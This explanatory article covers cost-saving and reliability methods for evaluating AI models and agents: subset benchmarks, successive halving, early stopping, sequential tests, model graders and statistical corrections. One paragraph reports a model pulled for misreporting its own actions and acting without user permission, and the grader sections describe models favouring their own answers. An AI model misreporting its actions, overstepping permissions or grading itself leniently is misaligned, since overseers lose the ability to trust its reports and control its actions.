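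Scores were harder to recover than rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the subsets predicted 90 per cent of the variation in full scores when the new agents used a familiar harness, but only 65 per cent when the harness was unfamiliar. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only rankings from the short test and calls the method inappropriate for claims about absolute ability. The method also needs five to ten agents that have already attempted every task, and enough tasks of middling difficulty, which make up only about four of SciCode's 65.

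Tasks of middling difficulty can also lead evaluators to underestimate running costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) found that agents cost an average of $4.38 per task on the hardest tasks in a subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with $2.59 on mid-range ones. Projecting the cost of the whole set from mid-range tasks alone would typically underestimate it by 20 per cent. Running a small random sample of tasks just to measure cost removed this error.

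### Choosing the next question during the test

A test can also choose its questions as it goes along. The method that Cordero Encinar and colleagues propose works like this:

1. Put questions into the same group if the older models got identical results on them.
2. Start by assuming that the new model will do about as well in each group as the older models did on average, and that its results will be similar in groups where theirs were.
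3. Run the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the new model's score on the full test, then update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate has settled and its 95 per cent credible interval is narrower than a width the user has chosen.

A question is valuable in step 3 if its result would help predict the results of many questions that haven't run yet. This value depends mainly on which questions have already run. Whether the model got them right matters only because the method occasionally uses those results to re-estimate how strongly the groups are related.

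The user doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance. But the interval describes only the score on this benchmark, and shrinks to zero once the model has answered every question. Suppose the clinic has a 500-question test on which its model would score about 70 per cent, and a well-chosen subset estimates that score to within 3 points. The full score would be within about 4 points of the model's rate of correct answers across all patients' questions, so the combined margin is √(3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup>), or about 5 points.

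### Do older models mislead about stronger ones?

The main objection to using a short test is that people usually test a new model because they expect it to be better than the old ones. The questions that separated last year's models may all be easy for it, and it may have improved on the questions that the short test left out because no earlier model could answer them.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method had to estimate a new model's full score after running it on at most 50 questions. When the researchers chose the "new" models at random from the same pool as the old ones, nearly every method beat the plain average of 50 random questions. One that combines item response theory with a selected set of questions cut the average error by 30 per cent. A simpler method, which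 takes random questions and uses the older models' results to learn how scores on those questions relate to full scores, cut it by 37 per cent. So choosing the questions carefully mattered less than using the older results well.

The researchers then used the best models as the new ones and weaker models as the old. Most methods no longer beat the plain average, but *augmented inverse propensity weighting* still did. It uses older results only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose the clinic's new model gets 70 per cent of a random sample right, and a formula based on older models predicts 71 per cent on that sample and 68 per cent on the full test. The sample was apparently 3 points too easy, so the method subtracts 3 from 70 and estimates 67 per cent.

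This method holds up better because when its predictions are too high or too low everywhere, the error cancels out of the difference. But the improvement over the plain average was modest and shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by more. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result on seven datasets. When the new models came from the top 30 per cent and the old ones from the rest, random sampling beat every method except this one, and the difference between the two was too small to tell which was better.

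*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) contrasts Zhang and colleagues' finding with a result from Cordero Encinar and colleagues, who treated the ten best models as new, discarded the next 20 per cent to create a gap, and drew the old models from the rest. Their method still beat the plain average of a random sample, especially when it had results from many older models. They conclude that choosing questions does help.

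The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both found a method that beats the plain average on stronger models, and both found that older results can improve an estimate from random questions. The method of Cordero Encinar and colleagues also chooses questions at random when too many look alike in the older results. It did so on four of the six benchmarks in tests with stronger new models, answers marked only right or wrong, and half of the available older models. Active selection worked best with finer scores, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. The clinic may not have access to those probabilities, and most agent tasks have no single correct answer.

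In both studies the "new" models already existed, and a real successor may differ more from the old ones. The clinic would be safer drawing questions at random and using older models only to correct the estimate. If the sample is a small part of the full test and the correlation between the predicted and actual results is 0.5, the correction reduces the variance by up to a quarter, as much as asking a third more questions would.

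### Dropping weak candidates in rounds

When the aim is to choose among many models, most of the money in a full comparison goes on models that are clearly not the best. *Successive halving* gives every candidate a small test, drops the worse half, and spends the same total amount on the survivors in the next round. The clinic could choose among eight models like this:

| Round | Models left | New questions for each | Answers to mark |
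|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 2 | 200 | 400 |

The two finalists have each answered 350 questions by the end. Giving all eight models that many would have meant marking 2,800 answers instead of 1,200. However, a good model could be eliminated after an unlucky first round.

Srinivasan and Menzies tested the method on recorded results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent evaluations. They simulated several strategies, each of which bought results at their recorded prices until its budget ran out and then recommended an agent. A recommendation succeeded if the agent's running cost was within a set limit and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best agent within that limit. The target was an 80 per cent success rate.

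Getting every result for 34 agent runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks cost $5,400. Successive halving reached the target for $354, or 6.6 per cent of that. Running every agent on the same randomly chosen tasks cost $756. Successive halving was the cheapest of five strategies on six of the seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the seventh.

These figures assume that the evaluator knows what each task will cost before running it, which evaluators rarely do when testing agents. Without that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest on only four benchmarks. The target is also lenient. On SciCode the data were not enough to separate any two agents, so any affordable choice counted as a success. On SWE-bench, even with a quarter of the full budget, the method picked the highest-scoring agent only 60.5 per cent of the time, although its choices were on average only 1.4 points worse than the best.

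Even the complete results often can't show that a more expensive agent is better. Srinivasan and Menzies listed the agents that no cheaper agent could match, in order of cost, so each agent scored higher than the one before it. Across the seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 increases in score from one agent to the next were not statistically significant. On SWE-bench, the top-scoring agent cost $170.78 to run and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16, but the difference was not statistically significant.

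The reason is the small number of tasks. Suppose two agents get different results on m tasks, and the same agent wins every time. If they were equally good, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>m</sup>, which first falls below 5 per cent when m is 6. With 48 tasks, a gap must therefore be at least 6/48, or 12.5 points, to be significant, and it usually has to be larger because each agent wins some tasks. The lack of a significant gap does not show that the cheaper agent is just as good. The researchers could say with reasonable confidence that the difference was within 10 points for only 4.8 per cent of the SWE-bench pairs.

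Successive halving can find a strong candidate with fewer runs, but it can't make the underlying test more precise. The winner, like the best of 30 prompts, also needs to be retested on fresh questions because its score is partly luck.

### Ending a run early

In a long agent task, the outcome may be clear well before the end. *EarlyEval* describes a coding agent that made the right one-line correction at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing it. Other agents keep repeating the same edit and getting the same error.

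The paper describes a system that learns such signs from other agents' completed runs on the same benchmark. After every step, one small classifier estimates the probability that the run will succeed, and another estimates the probability that it will fail. Both classifiers use the actions so far, the error messages, the text and, where available, the reference solution. If either probability reaches a set threshold, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

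On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95 per cent, the system stopped about 35 per cent of runs and was right about 95 per cent of those. It saved 26 per cent of the steps and changed the agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 75 per cent saved 63 per cent of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points.

The mistakes partly cancel out. Out of 500 tasks, the system would declare about 102 successes early and be wrong about roughly six of them. It would also declare about 72 failures early and be wrong about two or three. Together, these errors would add nearly four successes, or 0.8 points, which matches the average rise the paper reports.

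The system was less reliable with unfamiliar agents. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, predictions of success for agents with a new harness were right only 69 per cent of the time at the chosen threshold. Predictions of failure were right 92 per cent of the time, so the paper uses only failure predictions to rank agents on that benchmark. But a strong agent may recover from a position in which older agents always failed. When the classifiers had seen no runs by the same underlying model, two of the top three agents lost 3.6 and 4.6 points, while the average loss was 2.0.

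An evaluator can measure this error by picking a random fifth of the runs that the system would stop early and letting them finish. The evaluator can then use the share of wrong predictions among those runs to correct the score, though this gives up a fifth of the savings.

### Fewer attempts at each task

Some claims are about consistency, for example that an agent will succeed 60 times in a row on the same kind of task. Measuring this directly takes at least 60 attempts per task, and estimating it from five is unreliable. A model that succeeds on a task 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding in all five attempts. An evaluator who inferred a 100 per cent success rate from those attempts would predict 60 successes in a row with certainty, although the true chance is about 0.2 per cent.

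Tironi and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across all the tasks, and calculate the chance of repeated success from that distribution. They therefore don't assume that a model will always solve a task just because it succeeded in a few attempts. They used five attempts per task to estimate how often every attempt would succeed over 60 attempts, and how soon at least one would. On 3,600 science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 points to 1.4. On two collections of mathematics competitions, with 30 to 53 problems per contest, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8 on one and from 14.8 to 6.6 on the other.

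With only 30 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, because attempting each task five times doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and for very rare failures that assumption may determine most of the answer.

### Why stopping at the first good result is risky

Checking the results regularly and stopping when they look convincing would also save money, but with an ordinary significance test it produces too many false passes.

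Suppose the clinic will switch to a new model if it proves better than the present one, but the two are equally good. The clinic checks after every 100 questions, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as a test at the 5 per cent significance level shows a difference. The chance of finding a difference is about 19 per cent with these ten checks, compared with 5 per cent for a single check at the end. The new model looks better in half of those cases, so the chance of switching for no reason rises from 2.5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

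The gap between the two scores fluctuates by chance, and each check is another opportunity to find it unusually large. The ten checks share most of their data, so the total chance of a false positive is 19 per cent rather than the 40 per cent that ten tests on separate data would give. If the clinic kept adding questions and checking for ever, it would be certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

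Stopping an evaluation when the interval is narrow enough, as Cordero Encinar and colleagues do, is much less dangerous than stopping when the result is good.

### Tests that allow repeated checks

*Sequential tests* use a stricter threshold to make up for the extra checks. If the clinic plans all ten checks in advance, it can require a p-value below about 1.06 per cent at each one, which keeps the total chance of a false difference at 5 per cent.

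Another method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, lets the clinic check the result after every answer. Suppose the clinic would reject a model that answers 80 per cent of questions well and accept one that answers 90 per cent well. It starts with the number 1, then multiplies it by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 after each good answer and by 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 after each bad one. The clinic passes the model if the number reaches 20 and fails it if the number falls to 1/20.

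If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is 1. The number therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would make the game profitable on average. So the chance of a false pass is at most 5 per cent, however often the clinic checks the number. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of failing a model that is right 90 per cent of the time.

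A model can pass after as few as 26 answers if all of them are good. For a model that gives good answers 90 per cent of the time, the test takes roughly 75 answers on average, compared with about 130 for a fixed test with the same error rates. An unlucky sequence can take much longer, so the clinic needs to allow for that.

A *confidence sequence* applies this idea to estimates. It gives an interval after every answer, with a 95 per cent chance that *all* the intervals contain the true rate. The clinic can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and the latest interval is still valid. With one common method, the intervals are at least about one and a half times as wide as ordinary ones, and matching an ordinary interval's width would take more than twice as many questions.

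Both methods still need randomly drawn questions and correct marking.

### Which savings apply to a safety threshold?

For the clinic's limit of 1 dangerous reply in 1,000, a sequential test is valid but doesn't reduce the number of answers needed when the model is good. If the clinic designs the test around a model that fails once in 10,000 answers, it needs about 3,330 clean answers, compared with 3,000 in a fixed test. If one reply is dangerous, it needs about 5,880 answers, compared with 4,740 in a fixed test that allowed for one failure from the start. The extra answers let the clinic continue testing after a failure without raising the chance of a false pass.

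Stopping early saves work mainly on bad models. Rejecting a model early can't cause a false pass, so no correction is necessary. If the clinic has decided to allow no dangerous replies among 3,000, it can stop at the first one. A model that gives a dangerous reply once in every 100 would be rejected after about 100 replies on average, and the doctors would spend ten hours marking instead of 300.

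Corrections based on older models also work for absolute thresholds if the questions are a random sample. They help with ordinary success rates but hardly at all with rare failures. If no older model ever gave a dangerous reply to the test questions, their results can't predict which questions will get one from a new model.

Selecting questions of medium difficulty works only for ranking models. If every older model answers a question about kidney failure safely, this rule discards the question as uninformative, even though a new model's wrong answer could kill someone. Using the rule to test for dangerous replies would discard nearly the whole safety test.

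Successive halving also only ranks models, but it can reduce the time spent marking safety tests by leaving fewer models to test. Marking 3,000 answers from one finalist takes 300 hours, while marking 3,000 from each of the eight candidates would take 2,400. If the clinic wants the option of testing a second model when the finalist fails, the Bonferroni correction requires testing each at the 2.5 per cent significance level, which takes about 3,700 clean answers per model.

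Stopping a run early and predicting its result is safe only when the final result is all that matters. An agent that has fixed the bug by step 23 may still delete a database at step 40, and a run stopped in between would count as a success. Safety runs should therefore continue to the end unless the agent has already done something forbidden, in which case the run has failed whatever happens next, and stopping it also limits the damage.

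## When can an automated grader replace human judgement?

Even with a shortened test, each answer costs the clinic about $15 of a doctor's time to mark. Another language model could mark each one for a cent or less. The clinic can use those marks only if it knows how often they differ from the doctors' marks, and in which direction.

### Programs, experts and models as graders

| Grader | Cost per answer | What it can grade | Typical mistakes |
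|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, such as a unit test | Almost nothing once written | Only what a fixed rule can decide | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form; accepts a wrong one that satisfies the rule |
| Human expert | About $15 at the clinic | Anything the expert understands | Slips, tiredness, disagreement with other experts |
| Model grader | A cent or less | Any text | Too generous or too harsh; swayed by the order or length of answers, or by having written them |

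The cost estimate for a model grader assumes 2,000 tokens per answer at April 2026 prices, which *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists for 21 models and which range from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking what robots do and found that, in general, the cheaper and more frequent the verdicts are, the less you can tell from a high score whether the robot did its task.

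An exact checker is the best choice where a rule captures what matters, but no rule can decide whether medical advice is good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using language models to grade answers to such open-ended questions. The grader either scores one answer or picks the better of two. Comparing pairs can reveal smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models being tested.

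Human grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, notes that a new group of experts would give different scores, and that newer models can't feasibly be added once the original experts are unavailable.

### How closely do model graders agree with experts?

Suppose the clinic's doctors and a model grader mark the same 400 answers, chosen at random:

| | Doctors pass | Doctors fail | Total |
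|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 338 | 22 | 360 |
| Grader fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

They agree on 92 per cent of the answers. But a program that passed everything would agree with the doctors on 87 per cent, and this grader passed 22 of the 52 answers that the doctors failed. *Cohen's kappa* allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

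If the grader and the doctors kept their pass rates but marked independently, they would agree 79.6 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.13). Kappa is therefore 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Norman and colleagues tested their 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Raw agreement ranged from 79 to 85 per cent, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance explains only part of the gap. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the raw figures leave out the pairs that people called ties. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, so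 a grader that is good at one kind of marking may be poor at another.

Experts disagree with one another too, so a fairer test of a grader is whether it agrees with experts as often as they agree among themselves. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model graders agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader comparing research reports matched individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while two experts matched each other 58 per cent of the time, though on only ten pairs of reports. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with a background in tax law graded 20 statements, and all three agreed on only three. On a larger set, the model grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average human score. A grader can therefore be closer to the consensus than a single expert.

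A consensus among model graders may leave out a reasonable minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with three trained examiners on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules were clear, the models and examiners gave similar marks. On the contested answers, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and no model reproduced that reading. Agreement among many model graders is therefore weak evidence that a disputed mark is right.

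A grader can also agree with people on most answers and still get the overall score badly wrong. In the legal test *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader agreed with people on 88.3 per cent of answers. Most of the disagreements were answers that people passed and the grader failed, which made up 10.8 per cent of all answers, while the reverse made up only 0.9 per cent. The success rate was therefore 62.1 per cent according to the grader and 72.0 per cent according to people. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, the grader, GPT-5.4, was more lenient than people. It gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, and people gave 1.24.

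A grader's agreement with experts also depends on the scoring format. *RECITE* (2026) compared a grader with ten experts on revised eligibility criteria. For scores from 0 to 4, agreement (kappa) was 0.69, within the range found between experts, but for accept-or-reject decisions it was only 0.29.

An automated grader should be tested on the kind of answers it will mark, which in model evaluation are written by models. In *BenGER* (2026), a German law benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer when people had written the answers, but failed it when models had. The result is tentative because the comparison used a single expert's marks.

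### Order, length and self-preference

A grader that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. When Norman and colleagues showed graders every pair in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69 per cent of the time. Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated tests, so a grader's consistency does not show that it is accurate. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, the average grader favoured the first answer on every criterion.

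The usual remedy is to run both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three graders by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading answers.

Evidence on whether graders favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any grader, but that doesn't rule out a bias, because longer and shorter answers may also differ in quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people considered two answers equally good but the grader picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7 per cent of the time. *Judging the Judges* found that some models favoured padded answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), graders that also interpret images were more sensitive to length than to order. The clinic would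 have to check its own grader, for instance by padding some answers without changing their content.

Graders also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models showed this bias. Differences in answer quality can't explain the gap, because it compares rankings of the same answer. But the study compares the models' rankings only with one another, so it doesn't show which rankings were more accurate.

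In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests, and checked the answers by running the code. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, right 97 per cent of the time, yet it was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. One possible reason is that a model overlooks the same mistakes when grading that it made when writing. Precise yes-or-no criteria evidently don't prevent this bias.

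On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. In a test of how well models follow instructions, a majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The clinic should at least choose a grader from a different family than the models it is comparing.

### Correcting machine grades with human labels

The clinic may end up with thousands of answers that only a model has graded and a few hundred that doctors have marked too. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the doctors' marks alone give an imprecise estimate and the machine grades alone give a biased one. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them:

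estimate = mean machine grade on all cases + mean of (human grade − machine grade) on the labelled cases

Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers and passes 90 per cent, and the 400 answers in the table are a random sample of these. In that sample, the grader passed 12 more answers than the doctors did, so its pass rate was 3 points too high. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 90 − 3 = 87 per cent.

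The human grade minus the machine grade is −1 for 22 answers, 1 for ten and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.08 − 0.03<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.079, because the two disagree on 8 per cent of answers. The variance of a machine grade is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is therefore

√(0.079/400 + 0.09/10,000) = 1.4 percentage points

The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13/400), or 1.7 points. Reducing that to 1.4 points with human labels alone would take about 550. The machine grades save about 150 labels, or $2,250 of doctors' time, for at most $100 in grading fees plus the cost of generating the answers.

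The gain is modest because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 400 differences. Grading a million answers by machine instead of 10,000 would reduce the error only about as much as adding 20 human labels. Human labels also don't vary much when a model succeeds 87 per cent of the time. Their variance is 0.113, not far above the 0.079 for the differences. The gain is larger when the machine and human grades disagree less often, or when the success rate is nearer 50 per cent.

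| True success rate | Machine grader too generous by | Disagreement | 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 3 points | 8% | 550 |
| 87% | 1 point | 2% | 1,900 |
| 50% | 3 points | 8% | 1,100 |
| 87% | 3 points | 12% | 370 |

In the last row, the machine grades make the estimate worse than ignoring them would. A refinement called PPI++ largely avoids this by giving the machine grades less weight when they are less informative:

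estimate = mean human grade on the labelled cases + λ × (mean machine grade on all cases − mean machine grade on the labelled cases)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves the machine out. In the clinic's example, the best λ is about 0.66, which makes the 400 labels as informative as about 630.

The doctors must not pick the cases that look interesting. Most versions of the method assume that the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The correction also only predicts what the doctors would have said about all 10,000 answers, so if they follow an outdated guideline, the estimate will reflect that guideline too.

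### Why a correction may not carry over to another model

Subtracting the grader's 3-point overestimate from every model's score would not reliably correct the scores, because the grader's error depends on how many of a model's answers are good. Suppose a better model gives good answers 95 per cent of the time, and the grader still passes 97.1 per cent of good answers and 42.3 per cent of bad ones. It will then pass 0.95 × 97.1 + 0.05 × 42.3, or 94.4 per cent, of the model's answers. This is slightly below the true rate because there are fewer bad answers for the grader to pass by mistake. Subtracting 3 points would give 91.4 per cent, which is further from the truth than the raw score.

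The *Rogan-Gladen* formula, which comes from epidemiology, corrects for this by using the two pass rates directly:

true success rate = (reported rate − pass rate for bad answers)/(pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

For the better model this gives (94.4 − 42.3)/(97.1 − 42.3), or 95 per cent. The formula works for both models only if the grader's two pass rates are the same for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case study on biology questions in which the difference between a grader's two pass rates was 38 points for one model's answers and only 9 points for another's. Since the formula divides by that difference, a small difference magnifies any error. In the same case study, using one correction for two models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

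The clinic therefore needs doctors' labels for each model it compares. If labels are scarce, it is better to compare fewer models than to reuse a correction without checking it.

### Using a grader to screen for rare failures

A grader can be more useful as a filter for dangerous answers. Suppose it flags 300 of 10,000 answers as possibly dangerous, and doctors find that none is. The clinic also gives it 100 answers that doctors already know are dangerous, and it flags them all. Allowing for chance in both samples, the clinic can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 answer in 2,600 is dangerous. The doctors mark 300 new answers instead of 3,000, though someone also has to collect the 100 dangerous ones.

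This works only if the grader catches the model's real mistakes as well as it catches the 100 examples. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, tested models that check statements about videos. Some false statements denied that an event happened, while others kept the event and changed a detail. Choosing a checker by its accuracy on the first kind lowered accuracy on the second by 8.9 points. Similarly, a grader that catches every tenfold overdose may miss a subtle interaction between two drugs.

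Without that assumption, the doctors would have to check a random sample of the answers that the grader did not flag. By the rule of three, they would have to check about 3,000 and find no dangerous ones, so the grader would save them no work.

### Can a grader be trusted without any true labels?

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax*, an April preprint, that no method can guarantee a good estimate of a model's calibration without true labels. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level.

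In the proof, a model gives the same answers to the same questions in two possible worlds, say all with 90 per cent confidence. In the first world, 90 per cent of the answers are correct, so the calibration error is zero. In the second, only 50 per cent are correct, so the error is 40 points. A model grader that sees only the questions and answers has the same data in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate. An estimate of 20 points is wrong by 20 in both, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. More answers or a more capable grader would make no difference. Wang puts the worst-case error at 50 points or more.

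This is a worst-case bound from a single author, and it does not show that model graders are uninformative in practice. The proof lets the facts vary while the grader's verdicts stay the same, so the second world could be one in which penicillin doesn't kill bacteria. A grader trained on real medical texts has information about the actual world, so it can agree with experts. Wang also found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy in three models on MMLU, a large exam-style test. The paper's claim that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information about calibration" is therefore too strong for ordinary use.

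Trust in a grader must rest on some evidence about the truth. A few hundred human labels can be enough to estimate a success rate, but measuring calibration takes more. Wang calculates that a tester using the 14,042 questions of MMLU can detect differences of about 0.6 points in accuracy, but only differences of 2.8 points or more in calibration. The tester can do better by choosing which answers to label according to their confidence levels instead of at random.

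### When experts cannot judge the answer

Human labels are no remedy if the experts themselves can't recognise a right answer, for example in a 50-page proof at the limit of their field. Marro and colleagues propose a way to compare models in this situation that asks people to check only small, specific claims:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. If another model shows that either is faulty, the organisers drop the question.
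2. A second model answers the question. The first model accepts the answer or points to a specific error, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow.
3. Models with no part in the dispute vote on the alleged error. If they are unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise people decide, looking only at the disputed point.

Marro and colleagues tried this method on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable and correlated with results from ordinary tests. But a unanimous vote may reflect a mistake that all the voting models share. The method also works only when a short excerpt can reveal an error, which rules out many questions of judgement, such as whether a treatment plan is wise.

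Other partial checks remain, though they are better at exposing a bad model than at confirming a good one:

- *Contradictions.* A tester can ask the same yes-or-no question in two wordings. If the answers conflict for 12 per cent of questions, one of the two must be wrong each time, so at least 6 per cent of all the answers are wrong. A model can also be consistently wrong, so the true rate may be much higher.
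- *Planted errors.* A tester can insert mistakes into sound answers and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 40 out of 50, they probably miss at least a fifth of real errors too, and more if real errors are subtler.
- *Checkable parts.* Programs can confirm the arithmetic, the existence of cited sources or a formal proof, provided that the formal statement means what people think it means.
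- *Later outcomes.* A biopsy may settle a diagnosis that no doctor could confirm at the time. The result can take months, and patients whom the model wrongly reassured may never have the biopsy.

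## How should results from different tests be combined?

By now the clinic may have a success rate from marked answers, a clean run of 3,000 questions, and results from a week of red teaming and a month of supervised use. It has to make one decision from all of these. Averaging the scores, the obvious method, can lead the clinic to choose the wrong model.

### Why an average can hide the failure that matters

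Suppose the clinic scores two models from 0 to 100 on three measures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 92 | 84 |
| Questions handled without a nurse | 84 | 74 |
| Replies that are not dangerous | 99.0 | 99.95 |
| Average | 91.7 | 86.0 |

Model A's average score is almost six points higher than Model B's, yet Model A gives 10 dangerous replies in every 1,000, ten times the clinic's limit. Model B gives one in every 2,000. Their safety scores differ by less than one point, which changes the average by only a third of a point.

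Model B would win if the clinic gave safety about 19 times as much weight as each of the other measures. But with any fixed weights, enough good answers can still make up for a dangerous one. An average makes sense when a high score on one measure compensates for a low score on another. For example, the clinic can average success rates across topics, weighted by how often patients ask about each.

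OpenAI looked at separate results when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. In an overall score, gains elsewhere could have hidden both problems.

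### Required passes

The simplest alternative is to set a threshold for each test and reject a model that falls below any of them. Model A then fails, no matter how good its other answers are. This rule needs no probabilities, and the clinic can write it down before it sees any results.

The drawback of requiring a model to pass every test is that a good model has more chances to fail. If each test wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good models and the errors are independent, three tests together reject 27 per cent of them and ten tests reject 65 per cent. The clinic could instead accept any model that passes two tests out of three. That would reject only 3 per cent of good models, but if each test also passes 10 per cent of defective models, the share of defective models accepted would rise from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. The two-out-of-three rule is also reasonable only if all three tests measure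 the same thing. If one test covers hacking and the other two cover biology, passing both biology tests is no reason to overlook a failure in hacking.

A team under pressure may also repeat a failed test until the model passes. A defective model with a 10 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once in three. The clinic should therefore decide in advance what happens after a failure. It could require, for instance, that the supplier find and fix the cause, and that every test the fix could affect then be repeated on fresh cases.

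Requiring a model to pass every test also discards information. A model that barely clears every threshold counts the same as one that clears them all easily, and the clinic can't learn from the rule how likely an accepted model is to be defective.

### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule does give that probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of a defect after a result = odds before × (probability of the result if defective)/(probability of the result if good)

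Suppose again that the company that supplies the clinic's model thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new version is defective, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each of three tests passes 10 per cent of defective versions and 90 per cent of good ones, so each pass divides the odds by nine. After three passes they are

1/4 × 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/2,916

and the chance of a defect is about 0.03 per cent. If the version passes two tests and fails the third, the failure cancels one of the passes and the chance is 2.7 per cent, the same as after a single pass.

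How far a test result can be trusted depends on how likely the conclusion was to be correct before the test, as well as on the test's accuracy. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a checker that accepts 90 per cent of correct conclusions and 1 per cent of incorrect ones. If just 1 in 100 of the conclusions it receives is correct, only 48 per cent of those it accepts are correct. A red team that uses a model to produce thousands of suspected failures can have this problem, so a person should confirm the reports before anyone counts them as evidence.

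### When tests share a mistake

Dividing by nine three times assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of defective versions would pass all three tests because of a *common cause*, a single fact that makes several tests wrong in the same direction.

Out of 10,000 versions, 2,000 are defective and 8,000 are good. About 5,832 of the good ones pass all three tests. If errors are independent, only two defective versions pass all three. With the common cause, 100 defective versions pass for the shared reason and about two more pass by luck. Defective versions then make up 102 of the 5,934 that pass, or 1.7 per cent, which is fifty times the share with independent errors.

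Checking each test separately might not reveal this. The result is still 1.7 per cent if each test's overall false-pass rate is 10 per cent and the common cause accounts for half of it. The company could measure all three rates accurately and still be wrong by a factor of fifty, because the result depends on how often the tests give false passes together. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* likewise warns against multiplying the error probabilities of two checkers that share failure modes.

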